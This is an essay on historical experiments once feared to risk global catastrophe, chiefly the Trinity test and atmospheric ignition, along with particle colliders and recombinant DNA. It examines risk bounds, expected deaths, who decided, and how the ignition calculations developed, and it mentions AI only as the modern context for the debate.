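# Past experiments and technologies that risked global catastrophe, and what they justify for AI

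## What it means to accept a small chance of global catastrophe

Several times since 1945, scientists have gone ahead with work that some of them had feared might cause a worldwide disaster. The usual examples are the first atomic bomb test, the early experiments in joining DNA from different organisms, and two large particle colliders. No disaster followed, and nobody knows whether the chance of extinction was above zero in any of these cases. People still argue about them because they look like precedents, now most often for artificial intelligence (AI). If careful scientists once accepted a small chance of ending the world, it may be acceptable for others to do so, or the earlier scientists may have been wrong to accept it.

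Extinction risk here means the chance that an event kills all human beings. Global catastrophe also includes disasters that some people survive.

The question first came up during the Second World War, when physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether its heat might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the planet. They studied the problem, became convinced that this would not happen, and carried on. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the officials who oversaw the project, watched the test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 from about ten miles away. He expected a quick flash, but the light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds. In *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*, Conant (1945) wrote the next day that he instantly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility "jokingly referred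 to a few minutes earlier". Emilio Segrè, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled having a similar thought in an excerpt on the history site Bunk.

Their fright shows that at least two people close to the project had not entirely dismissed the idea, whatever the calculations showed, but it is not evidence that the danger was real.

### The cases

The 1945 test, code-named Trinity, raised the fear of atmospheric ignition, the self-sustaining fusion reaction just described.

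In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might convert the ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.

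In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, switched on the Large Hadron Collider amid public worry about microscopic black holes.

The remaining case is recombinant DNA, which biologists make by joining DNA from different organisms and usually copy inside bacteria. Molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to set rules for the work, and in 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated whether to allow it.

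Recombinant DNA posed a different kind of risk from the physics experiments. The main fear was that altered organisms would escape and cause epidemic disease or cancer, not that they would end all life, and nobody calculated a probability that the participants agreed on. The harm could also have varied in severity. A leaky laboratory might infect one technician and so give some warning, whereas a strangelet that destroyed the planet would give no usable warning. Biologists could therefore hope to learn from small accidents, while physicists had to settle the question beforehand, using theory and evidence from comparable natural events.

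### Estimates, bounds and arguments that something cannot happen

Nobody measured the risk of these experiments, though people often talk as if somebody had. The scientists made several kinds of claims about it, and much of the later confusion comes from mixing them up.

A risk estimate is an attempt to state how likely a disaster is, and it may be too high or too low. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) gives the example of a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. Researchers can estimate this chance because asteroids have hit the Earth before and will again.

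A risk bound claims less. It is a figure that, according to some argument, the chance of disaster does not exceed. Suppose nature has already run something very like the proposed experiment *n* times and nothing terrible came of it. If the chance of disaster in each run were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*) for small *p*.

If the chance of catastrophe per run, *p*, is 1/*n*, the probability of *n* runs without a catastrophe is about 37%, so a clean record hardly counts against that value. If *p* is 3/*n*, the probability falls to about 5%, which is low enough for many scientists to reject the value. By that standard, a million clean runs would give an upper bound on *p* of about three in a million. But the record gives no reason to think that *p* is near the bound, since the value that fits a clean record best is zero.

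The empirical bounds for RHIC rested on this kind of reasoning, with cosmic rays supplying the natural collisions. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the mathematical physicist Adrian Kent (2000) stressed that we can learn nothing about the actual value of the risk from a negative result of this form, and that the risk was exactly zero if current physical theory is correct. He also noted that the bounds needed theoretical assumptions about how strangelets would form and behave, both in nature and in the machine. If those assumptions are wrong, the bounds are invalid.

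Finally, there are arguments that the disaster cannot happen, which may involve plenty of arithmetic and still yield no probability. The Los Alamos work on atmospheric ignition was like this. Kent finds it convincing but notes that no one could derive a quantitative risk estimate from it. (Years later Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly put the risk at three in a million, but no known calculation supports that figure.) How far to trust an impossibility argument depends on how well people understand the physics and how carefully they have checked the reasoning, and neither is easy to quantify.

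Kent proposes a worst-case test for decision-makers who are given an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe, which is whether they would go ahead if they knew the true chance equalled the bound. If they would, the bound is reassurance enough. If they would not, the experiment may still be safe, but the case for it needs further support, presumably from theory. This seems to me the right way to read a bound, since the true chance could be as high as the bound itself.

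The theory and the bound may share assumptions, though, so one mistake could invalidate both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives an engineering example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because the same fire might destroy them all.

Bounds are also easy to misread. Rowe and Beard note that policy makers and the media tend to turn a range into a single figure, sometimes by treating one end as a prediction. Both critics and defenders of a collider can make this mistake by citing "less than 1 in 50 million" as the actual probability of catastrophe, whether to argue that the danger is real or that it is tiny.

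### Expected deaths

Probabilities this small are hard to think about, and risk analysts often convert them into expected deaths, which are the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the use of "risk" for this kind of product to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety, and describes this as the word's standard technical meaning in many disciplines today.

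One of the bounds for RHIC put the chance of destroying the Earth, over the ten years that the collider was due to run, below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. The world then had about 6 billion people. Kent multiplied the two:

(1 / 50,000,000) × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

The figure of 120 deaths is an average over a very large number of imagined worlds that each take the same gamble, not a forecast that 120 people would die. The collider would either destroy the Earth and kill everyone or it would not, and the second was overwhelmingly likely even if the risk was as high as 1 in 50 million. Because that risk was an upper bound, 120 is also an upper bound. The true number of expected deaths might have been twelve, a millionth of one, or, if the physics was right, none.

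Still, the conversion is useful because it accounts for everyone exposed to the risk. A 1 in 50 million chance of death is small for any one person; Kent compares it with a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But a single decision would expose everyone on Earth to it at once. Kent defends the measure with two ordinary principles of risk analysis. People are reasonably averse to gambling with large losses, which is why they buy insurance, and the loss of *N* lives is at least *N* times as bad as the loss of one. Together these imply that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as the certain death of 120.

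Not everyone accepts expected deaths as the right measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two objections.

- It rules out special caution about big disasters. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies comes to 0.001 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die comes to 0.0005. The measure therefore favours the second, though a reasonable person might prefer the first.
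- It ignores how the danger falls on people. Exposing one person to a 90% chance of death (0.9 expected deaths) comes out better than exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each (1.0).

The first objection is no reason to dismiss the 120 expected deaths. If catastrophes deserve extra caution, 120 expected deaths from a threat to everybody are worse than they look. The figure also excludes everyone who would otherwise have lived later. The second objection is more serious, since it shows that two gambles with nearly the same expected deaths can differ morally in ways that expected deaths don't measure.

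For recombinant DNA nobody could do the sum at all. There was no agreed probability to put into it, and no agreed death toll.

### What to ask of each case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts throwing a brick at somebody from a high building with throwing one off without checking who is below, to show that probabilities do not obviously capture the moral difference between two acts. It matters whether the harm is intended, and whether the people in danger have accepted the risk. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) starts from three roles, of which a person may have one or more: being exposed to the risk, benefiting from it, and making the decision. Some combinations are ethically suspect, most obviously when the decision-maker benefits and other people bear the risk.

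For the cases here, that suggests six questions.

- Who decided? Kent complains that the acceptable level of catastrophe risk depends on the personal criteria of whichever scientists the heads of a laboratory choose to consult.
- Who bore the risk? For extinction the answer is everyone, including the deciders and their children. That gives them a motive for care which the owner of a polluting factory may lack. It does not give them anyone else's permission.
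- What chance of disaster did they think tolerable, and did they fix it before or after seeing the calculations?
- What evidence supported the claim of safety, and on whom did the burden of proof fall? Scientists normally require proof before they accept that an effect exists. An airline with a suspect engine does the reverse, and grounds the aircraft until it knows better.
- What was there to gain, and for whom?
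- Could anyone have refused?

No society could give every person exposed to a risk a veto over it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a single objector could then stop everyone else in town from driving. It suggests that people may instead expose each other to slight dangers, as drivers do, if the arrangement is fair and benefits each of them.

Trinity fails that test badly. People in Japan shared any risk of atmospheric ignition equally with people in New Mexico, yet the people who made the decision hoped to gain a weapon to use against Japan. Trinity was also secret, so the public in neither country could object. The colliders do better because the knowledge they produce is open to everyone, although most of humanity had no say in them either. In Cambridge, the city council had the power to block recombinant DNA research.

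### A right decision and a good outcome

Whether a decision was right given what the deciders knew is a separate question from whether it turned out well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bridge that has to carry a single, very heavy load and has a 50% chance of collapse without reinforcement. Somebody decides not to reinforce it, and it holds. Hardly anyone would say this was the right decision, but a theory that judges acts purely by their actual results implies that it was.

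The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, shows that people do not keep the two questions apart in practice. A drunk driver who swerves onto an empty pavement receives little blame. If he hits pedestrians there, we hold him guilty of their deaths, although he was equally reckless. Nagel thinks this seems irrational on reflection, but that we cannot stop doing it. He argues that we can judge a political decision made under uncertainty by what the deciders could have known, but that a second judgment has to wait for the result. He makes one exception, which is relevant to the cases here, for acts so risky that no result can make them all right.

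The physics cases differ from the bridge and the driver, where things really could have gone the other way. The grass snake, another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, may be a closer match. A person who does not know whether the snake is poisonous runs no risk of poisoning, because the species has no poison. If she hands it to a child, the child is in no danger from poison, and luck plays no part in that. She has still done something wrong, because for all she knew the snake could kill.

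The decision to go ahead with the Trinity test in July 1945 has to be judged by how good the reasons were, at the time, for thinking that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. If air cannot sustain a fusion reaction, the people at the test did not escape that catastrophe by luck, and the fact that it didn't happen doesn't show whether their decision was justified.

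## What physicists calculated about igniting the atmosphere

The worry about the atmosphere came out of plans for a second, larger kind of bomb. An atomic bomb releases energy through fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, brought a small group of theorists to Berkeley, California, where they discussed the idea. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski.

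In a 1991 interview, printed in the journalist John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller came into the office one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. If its heat could set off deuterium, perhaps it could also set off nitrogen, which makes up most of the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei might collide and turn into oxygen and carbon, releasing a lot of energy, which might make more nitrogen fuse.

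Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was on holiday there. (Nautilus, a science magazine, dates the journey to July 1943, but Bethe's account puts it in 1942.) *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), drawing on Compton's memoirs, reports that the two men concluded further experiments were needed to confirm that the air could not undergo such a runaway reaction.

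Bethe, who had worked out the main fusion reactions in the Sun a few years earlier, calculated whether the atmosphere could ignite. He found it "just incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to react, and he recalled that Teller was soon convinced, as was Oppenheimer on his return. In a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, Bethe said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Bethe was recalling these events forty or fifty years later, after his answer had prevailed, so his account may make the matter sound more settled in 1942 than it was.

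### Why nitrogen is so hard to ignite

Every nucleus has a positive charge, so any two nuclei repel each other. To fuse, they have to come almost into contact, and the energy this takes is called the Coulomb barrier. A hydrogen nucleus has one unit of charge and a nitrogen nucleus has seven, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. The barrier between two nitrogen nuclei is about 8.6 million electronvolts (MeV). Physicists use the electronvolt to measure the energy of single particles.

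Heat gives the nuclei their speed, and physicists often express very high temperatures in MeV too. One MeV corresponds to nearly 12 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the air or water around an atomic bomb reaches only about a million degrees, or roughly 0.0001 MeV, because the bomb also has to heat its own casing and firing mechanism.

| | Degrees | MeV |
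|---|---|---|
| Air around an atomic bomb of 1946 | about 1 million | 0.0001 |
| Centre of an ordinary star | about 20 million | 0.002 |
| Temperature at which nitrogen fusion comes closest to sustaining itself | over 100 billion | just over 10 |

Nuclei with too little energy to cross the barrier sometimes fuse, because they have a small chance of quantum tunnelling through it. The physicist George Gamow had worked out in 1928 how this chance depends on energy. It drops extremely steeply as energy decreases, and at a million degrees almost no nitrogen would react.

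The physicists also had to calculate how fast the air would cool. Air this hot is a plasma, in which the electrons have separated from their nuclei. The fragments from a fusion reaction collide with nuclei and electrons and transfer energy to them. When a fast electron is deflected by a nucleus, it emits X-rays called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). The surrounding air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. The reaction can keep going only if fusion supplies energy faster than the electrons radiate it.

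Several scientists wrote to Bethe asking why, in that case, the stars burn. He answered that a star is so large that radiation escapes only with great difficulty, so the middle stays hot. Even then the burning is slow. He wrote that at the Sun's temperature, the carbon there would take several million years to react with hydrogen, which is far too slow for an explosion. A bomb heats a tiny region by comparison, and to a lower temperature, and the surroundings drain the heat away at once.

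### What physicists had worked out by July 1945

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is the document people usually cite on this question. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, although popular accounts often treat it as the calculation that cleared the way for that test. Nautilus may add to the confusion by including the report in the wartime story without giving its date.

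The record of the earlier work is much thinner. Bethe made an estimate in 1942. At Los Alamos, Teller then gave the problem to Konopinski, who in Bethe's recollection wrote "one or two very good papers" on it with a colleague. Later writers refer to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, but no public copy seems to exist. The best evidence of what the wartime calculations showed is probably the official technical history that the philosopher David Hawkins wrote in 1947. Nautilus quotes his summary that "no matter how high the temperature, energy loss would exceed energy production" by a reasonable factor. LA-602 reaches the same conclusion, so it may well be an improved version of an existing argument, though not all of its figures were necessarily available in July 1945.

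In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher describes secret measurements at the University of Notre Dame, where physicists used a particle accelerator to study how electrons and radiation interact with matter. Wiescher says the measurements confirmed Compton's estimates of how quickly a fireball would lose energy. The physicists had therefore tested at least part of the cooling side of the balance, but they had no such data for the heating side because nobody had yet measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse.

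Physicists have disagreed about how much this gap mattered. Wiescher and Langanke think that without those data nobody could call ignition impossible. Bethe told Horgan in a 1991 interview that it was "absolutely clear" before the test that ignition would not happen, and that during the test he worried only that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would fail. Teller took a middle position in a letter to Fermi on 31 October 1945. He wrote that there was not the remotest possibility that the planned hydrogen bomb would ignite the air, but that in his opinion the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions had then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier uncertainty look large by comparison. Still, he had helped do the calculation and was writing only three months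 after Trinity, so his letter is better evidence of how things looked at the time than Bethe's interview.

### The balance of heating and cooling in LA-602

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller supposed that something had heated a patch of air, to any temperature, and asked whether fusion could then spread through the rest. They did not base the calculation on any particular bomb. Where they were unsure of the physics, they made a policy of "exaggerating the dangers".

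They exaggerated the heating in several ways.

- **Energy yield.** Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into various products. The report's authors assumed that every reaction gave a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), with 17.7 MeV of energy. One other reaction releases more, but it is rare, and the energy comes out as gamma rays that would do little to heat the air.
- **Reaction rate.** Physicists express the likelihood of a reaction as a cross-section, the target area that one nucleus presents to another. The authors took the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), as though nuclei fused whenever they touched. They did the calculation twice, once with this figure at every energy, as if the Coulomb barrier did not exist, and once with the figure falling off below the barrier as Gamow's theory requires.
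- **Sharing of heat.** They let all the fusion energy go to the nuclei first and only afterwards leak to the electrons. This keeps the nuclei, which do the fusing, hotter than the electrons, which do the radiating.

They also considered other reactions. Intense heat over an ocean would raise clouds of steam, whose hydrogen might react with nitrogen, but hydrogen nuclei make a smaller target than nitrogen nuclei. Fragments from one fusion might also strike fresh nitrogen and start another reaction. Measured cross-sections for neutrons and alpha particles were about an eighth of a barn at most, so these reactions could add little to a calculation that already allowed 2 barns for nitrogen.

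The energy gained per second, for each nitrogen nucleus, is then

gain = ½ × *n* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × *Q*.

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), *σ* is the cross-section, *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and *Q* is the 17.7 MeV from each reaction. The brackets mean an average over the speeds that occur at a given temperature. The formula includes a half because each reaction uses up two nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, the gain is about 1.3 MeV per microsecond (a millionth of a second). A nucleus at that temperature has about 15 MeV of kinetic energy, so on these assumptions fusion would supply another 15 MeV in about 11 microseconds if the air lost no energy in the meantime.

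For the losses, the authors worked out how hot the electrons would get, by finding the temperature at which they radiated energy as fast as they received it from the nuclei. They then divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the "safety factor":

safety factor = energy lost per second / energy gained per second.

The reaction could sustain itself if the ratio of energy lost by the air to energy produced by fusion fell below 1. At low temperatures the ratio is in the thousands. It drops as the air gets hotter, because more of the nuclei have enough energy to fuse, and reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* calls this decline "disquieting". At that minimum, the air would still lose energy 60% faster than fusion could replace it, even with the fusion rate deliberately set too high.

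### Heating enough air

The safety factor of 1.6 applies only if something has heated the air to more than 100 billion degrees, and heating a small pocket would not be enough. The alpha particles from fusion travel about 57 metres through air before they give up their energy. In a smaller fireball, most of them would escape into cold air, so the physicists took a sphere with a radius of 57 metres as the smallest volume a bomb would have to heat.

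Such a sphere contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Giving each one 15 MeV would take 6 × 10³² MeV, not counting energy that goes to the electrons. The complete fission of a kilogram of bomb material releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so supplying that energy would take over a million kilograms, even if all of it fissioned and all of the energy went into the air. The authors thought that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this, which raises the requirement to over a hundred million kilograms. Trinity's yield of about 20 kilotons corresponds to the fission of roughly one kilogram, so the bomb fell short by a factor of about a hundred million.

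Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also considered a variant, first suggested by Teller, in which the nitrogen turns into oxygen and carbon. These heavier fragments stop sooner, so a sphere of 7 metres, containing about 500 times less air, would be enough. Trinity would still have been too weak by a factor of about 200,000. This reaction also releases less energy, which makes the safety factor larger.

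Even a gigantic bomb would not overcome this problem. X-rays mostly escape a small fireball without hitting anything, but in a large one many collide with hot electrons on the way out and, on average, take energy from them. Because of this effect, a form of Compton scattering, a fireball large enough to keep its alpha particles loses heat in an extra way that the factor of 1.6 leaves out. According to "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", this loss would stop a wave of fusion within a few hundred metres even if one started. The paper concluded that a chain reaction in air was impossible even with bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the volume of a cube ten metres on each side.

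The last page of the report is less certain than this. It allows for a "distant" chance that some less simple kind of burning might keep itself going, since the report analyses only a plain, flat wave. It warns that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe, through ground shock and radioactive contamination of the air. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, but calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) says the report found "no risk" of a chain reaction, which fits the abstract fairly well but not the last page.

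### Why 1.6 is not a probability

The safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio between two rates of energy flow, under conditions that no bomb could produce. It doesn't give the odds of disaster or show that the escape was narrow. It is like an engineer's finding that a bridge could carry 1.6 times the weight of a lorry millions of times heavier than any that exists. Nobody could work out the chance of the bridge collapsing from that figure alone.

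The ratio of 1.6 can't be converted into an estimate of the risk or a bound on it. Ignition would have required the true gain to be higher than the physicists calculated, the true loss to be lower, or both, by a combined factor of more than 1.6. The bomb would also have had to heat the air far more than they thought possible. To get a probability, they would have had to judge how likely they were to have made errors that large, and they did not. Because they chose assumptions meant to overstate the gain, errors in those assumptions were more likely to make the real margin larger than the calculated one. But the ratio doesn't cover processes they had overlooked, as they acknowledged when they mentioned less simple kinds of burning.

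The ratio also looks alarming only because LA-602 assumes such a high temperature. Bethe had published his article five months before LA-602, while the US Navy was preparing to test atomic bombs at sea and some people were asking whether the ocean might burn. One of the doubters was Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics but not a nuclear physicist, who wrote that the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe seemed "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Bethe answered that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins". His answer is consistent with LA-602, because he was describing air at a million degrees, where hardly any nuclei fuse, while LA-602 looks for the worst temperature imaginable.

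Bethe also considered how his estimate might be wrong. He thought the greatest danger in such estimates was a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react far more readily than the general theory predicts. He assumed the strongest resonance possible and still ended up many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. The stars provided a partial check, since they contain the same elements as air and water, and any very reactive ones would have burned away. Bethe admitted that this evidence was only supplementary, because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also came from theory. He wanted a new, detailed study before any test of an improved bomb.

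In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee made the missing measurements, using a new accelerator to collide nitrogen nuclei. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than the geometric cross-section implied, so the 1946 assumption had been pessimistic. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who took the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the data.

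### The fear returns in 1975

LA-602 stayed secret until the 1970s. By then the public had read a different version of the story in a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which gave Compton's supposed limit of three chances in a million. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, used that figure in "The Ultimate Catastrophe", a November 1975 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes his scenario, in which a nuclear explosion ignites all the nitrogen in the air and all the hydrogen in the oceans, and the planet melts to its core.

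Bethe replied bluntly in the same journal: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." This was a fair answer to Dudley, who had treated a number from a magazine as a physicist's result. Bethe's claim was stronger than the one Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had made in their closing paragraph, but by 1975 there was much more evidence for it.

Much of that evidence is in Batzel (1975), *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, a letter that Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, sent to the government's energy research agency that December. He wrote that physicists had now measured nitrogen fusion at energies near the Coulomb barrier, and that below it the rate fell off as Gamow's theory predicted. He knew of no way to reach even a tenth of the temperature required. He also argued that, whatever the reaction rate, air contains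 too little fuel for its volume to stay hot. Even if every nitrogen nucleus in a volume of air fused and the energy reached equilibrium between matter and radiation, the temperature would be less than 0.0015 MeV, because over 99% of the energy would end up as radiation.

Batzel's staff also ran new computer calculations, with assumptions even more pessimistic than those of 1946. For the atmosphere, they set the nitrogen cross-section at five times the geometric value for energies above the barrier, and at 1 barn for energies far below it, where the true value is tiny. They then simulated the release of 375 megatons in far less than a microsecond, from a device lighter for its power than they believed anyone could build. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion.

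For the ocean, they assumed a 500-megaton source and water with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, which fuses much more easily than ordinary hydrogen. Fusion added 0.006% before it stopped. It did not spread even when they replaced the sea with pure heavy water under high pressure. Batzel concluded that it was "completely impossible" for the air or the sea to sustain fusion.

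Dudley accepted some of the criticisms in a further letter but raised new possibilities, including the fusion of ordinary hydrogen in seawater. The editor of the *Bulletin* ended the exchange without letting Bethe answer, noting that this reaction needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun.

Batzel's letter mentioned a paper that two of his physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, were preparing. It appeared in *Physical Review A* four years later as *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (Weaver and Wood, 1979). Earlier studies had tested whether particular reactions would spread, but Weaver and Wood worked out what any such reaction would need to travel indefinitely through a layer of gas or liquid. They separately analyzed matter about as hot as the radiation passing through it and matter much hotter than that radiation.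 They found that neither the air nor the oceans could meet the conditions under any circumstances.

Their method also shows that an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as the real one could sustain a detonation, but setting it off would take an explosion of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded about 50 megatons, which is 400,000 times too small.

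## The decision to go ahead with the Trinity test

By July 1945 the physicists who had studied atmospheric ignition were convinced that it could not happen. Whether the project was right to go ahead also depends on who else knew about the question, what they believed, and what they hoped to gain from the test. The evidence on this is patchy, and much of it comes from recollections many years later.

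### Who knew and who decided

There seems to be no record of anyone formally accepting a risk of ignition, and the decisions that people later described were about other things. By Compton's account, retold in Nautilus, he and Oppenheimer agreed at their meeting by the lake in Michigan to keep working on the bomb, because German scientists might be building one, and to try to work out how great the danger was. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, began planning a test to find out whether the bomb would work, as Groves recalls in a passage of his memoir reprinted in Isegoria's *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb* (2025). Bethe had been satisfied since 1942 that the air would not ignite, and nothing suggests that Oppenheimer or Groves reopened the matter.

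Compton was one of the first people to hear of the danger, but he may have known less than others about how the theorists had answered it. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's own calculations or Konopinski's "much better" ones, and that the idea went on "spooking in his mind". But Bethe is unlikely to have known everything Compton read, and according to Wiescher, Compton made his own estimates of how fast a fireball would cool.

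It is less clear whether anyone told the politicians. A reader commenting on Restricted Data, the blog of the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein, reports that Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine* found no evidence that the scientists raised the issue with American civilian authorities. This report is second-hand, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that nobody spoke. But if it is right, Hitler heard more about the danger than Roosevelt or Truman did. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, wrote in 1970 that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue indefinitely and got no clear answer, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the prospect. The same reader says this is why Hitler turned down the bomb. Nautilus attributes the decision to German scientists' doubts that they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war.

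The clearest evidence from 1945 is Conant's notes and Teller's letter to Fermi, both written after the test. Everything else people quote about the mood at the time comes from memoirs and interviews, including the two best-known parts of the story, Fermi's bet and Compton's odds.

### Fermi's wager

Groves recalled being "a bit annoyed" before the test when Fermi offered his fellow scientists wagers on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Slashdot quotes this recollection from Garrett Graff's 2025 oral history of the bomb. *The Trinity Test*, a US government history, and a 1992 newspaper column on Science Musings tell the story in almost the same words. These accounts appear to copy Groves's recollection, so they don't independently support it.

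Bethe told Horgan that Fermi did not believe in the danger and proposed the bet "just to relieve the tension", and that maybe a few people took it. Conant wrote the day after the test that people had been joking about ignition minutes beforehand, but he mentioned neither Fermi nor a bet. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, the historian James Hershberg says that Fermi "supposedly" took bets. I think Fermi probably did offer the bet, since two people who were there remembered it and Conant's notes are consistent with this, but nobody seems to have recorded the offer at the time.

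Even if he did, the bet is not evidence of how likely he thought ignition was. Anyone who bet on the end of the world could never collect, so taking that side would have been foolish at any odds.

Jason Matheny, when he directed the Georgetown University research centre CSET, repeated a version of the story in which Fermi "by one account" put the probability of igniting the atmosphere as high as 10%, and in which the calculations were done only after the test. He gave no source for the 10% figure. The second claim is wrong, because Bethe worked on the problem in 1942 and Konopinski soon after.

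People also confuse Fermi's offer with a real betting pool on the size of the explosion. According to Science Musings, the senior scientists each put in a dollar. Teller guessed the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, Bethe 8,000 and Oppenheimer 300. The actual yield was about 21,000 tons. Their guesses about their own bomb differed by a factor of 150, which is a good reason not to overrate how well they could predict. But the highest guess was only about twice the actual yield, and according to the 1946 calculation, the bomb was about a hundred million times too weak to ignite the air.

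### Compton's three in a million

The only probability attributed to a leader of the project comes from "The Bomb – The End of the World?", a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck had interviewed Compton. According to Kent, Compton told her that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe had turned out to be greater than three in a million, and that calculation had shown it to be "slightly less".

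Later accounts give two versions of the number. Nautilus also reports three in a million, but Horgan writes that Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in *three million*, which is nine times smaller. Buck very probably wrote three in a million. Kent cites her article directly, Nautilus agrees with him, and the two phrases are easy to confuse.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. If the chance had been exactly at the limit, the expected deaths would have been

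- three in a million: 0.000003 × 2.3 billion ≈ 6,900
- one in three million: 2.3 billion / 3 million ≈ 770.

These figures are based on a number printed in a magazine and are not estimates of what Trinity risked. The true number of expected deaths may well have been zero.

It is not certain that Compton gave the number. *The American Weekly* was not known for careful research, and Nautilus points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. The memoir also seems to set a different standard. In Wiescher and Langanke's summary, Compton and Oppenheimer wanted confirmation that the air *could not* sustain the reaction. That standard requires an argument that the reaction was impossible and does not allow for an acceptable chance of it.

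Bethe was sure the figure was worthless but gave different explanations of it over the years. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 1991 he explained it by saying that Compton had not seen the calculations. In April 2000 Kent asked him about it through another physicist, Kurt Gottfried. Bethe replied, as Kent reports in a footnote, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". He added that the analysis by Konopinski and his colleagues allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because no plausible process could create the conditions for ignition.

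Kent agrees that the figure can't be justified, but thinks Compton probably did say it. As far as he knows, Compton never corrected Buck's account. Kent argues that if Buck had misquoted him, Compton could easily have said so, and would surely have wanted to clear himself of the charge of gambling with humanity's future. This argument is reasonable but not very strong. Kent notes that the article caused no controversy in 1959, so Compton may have felt no pressure to reply, and he died three years later.

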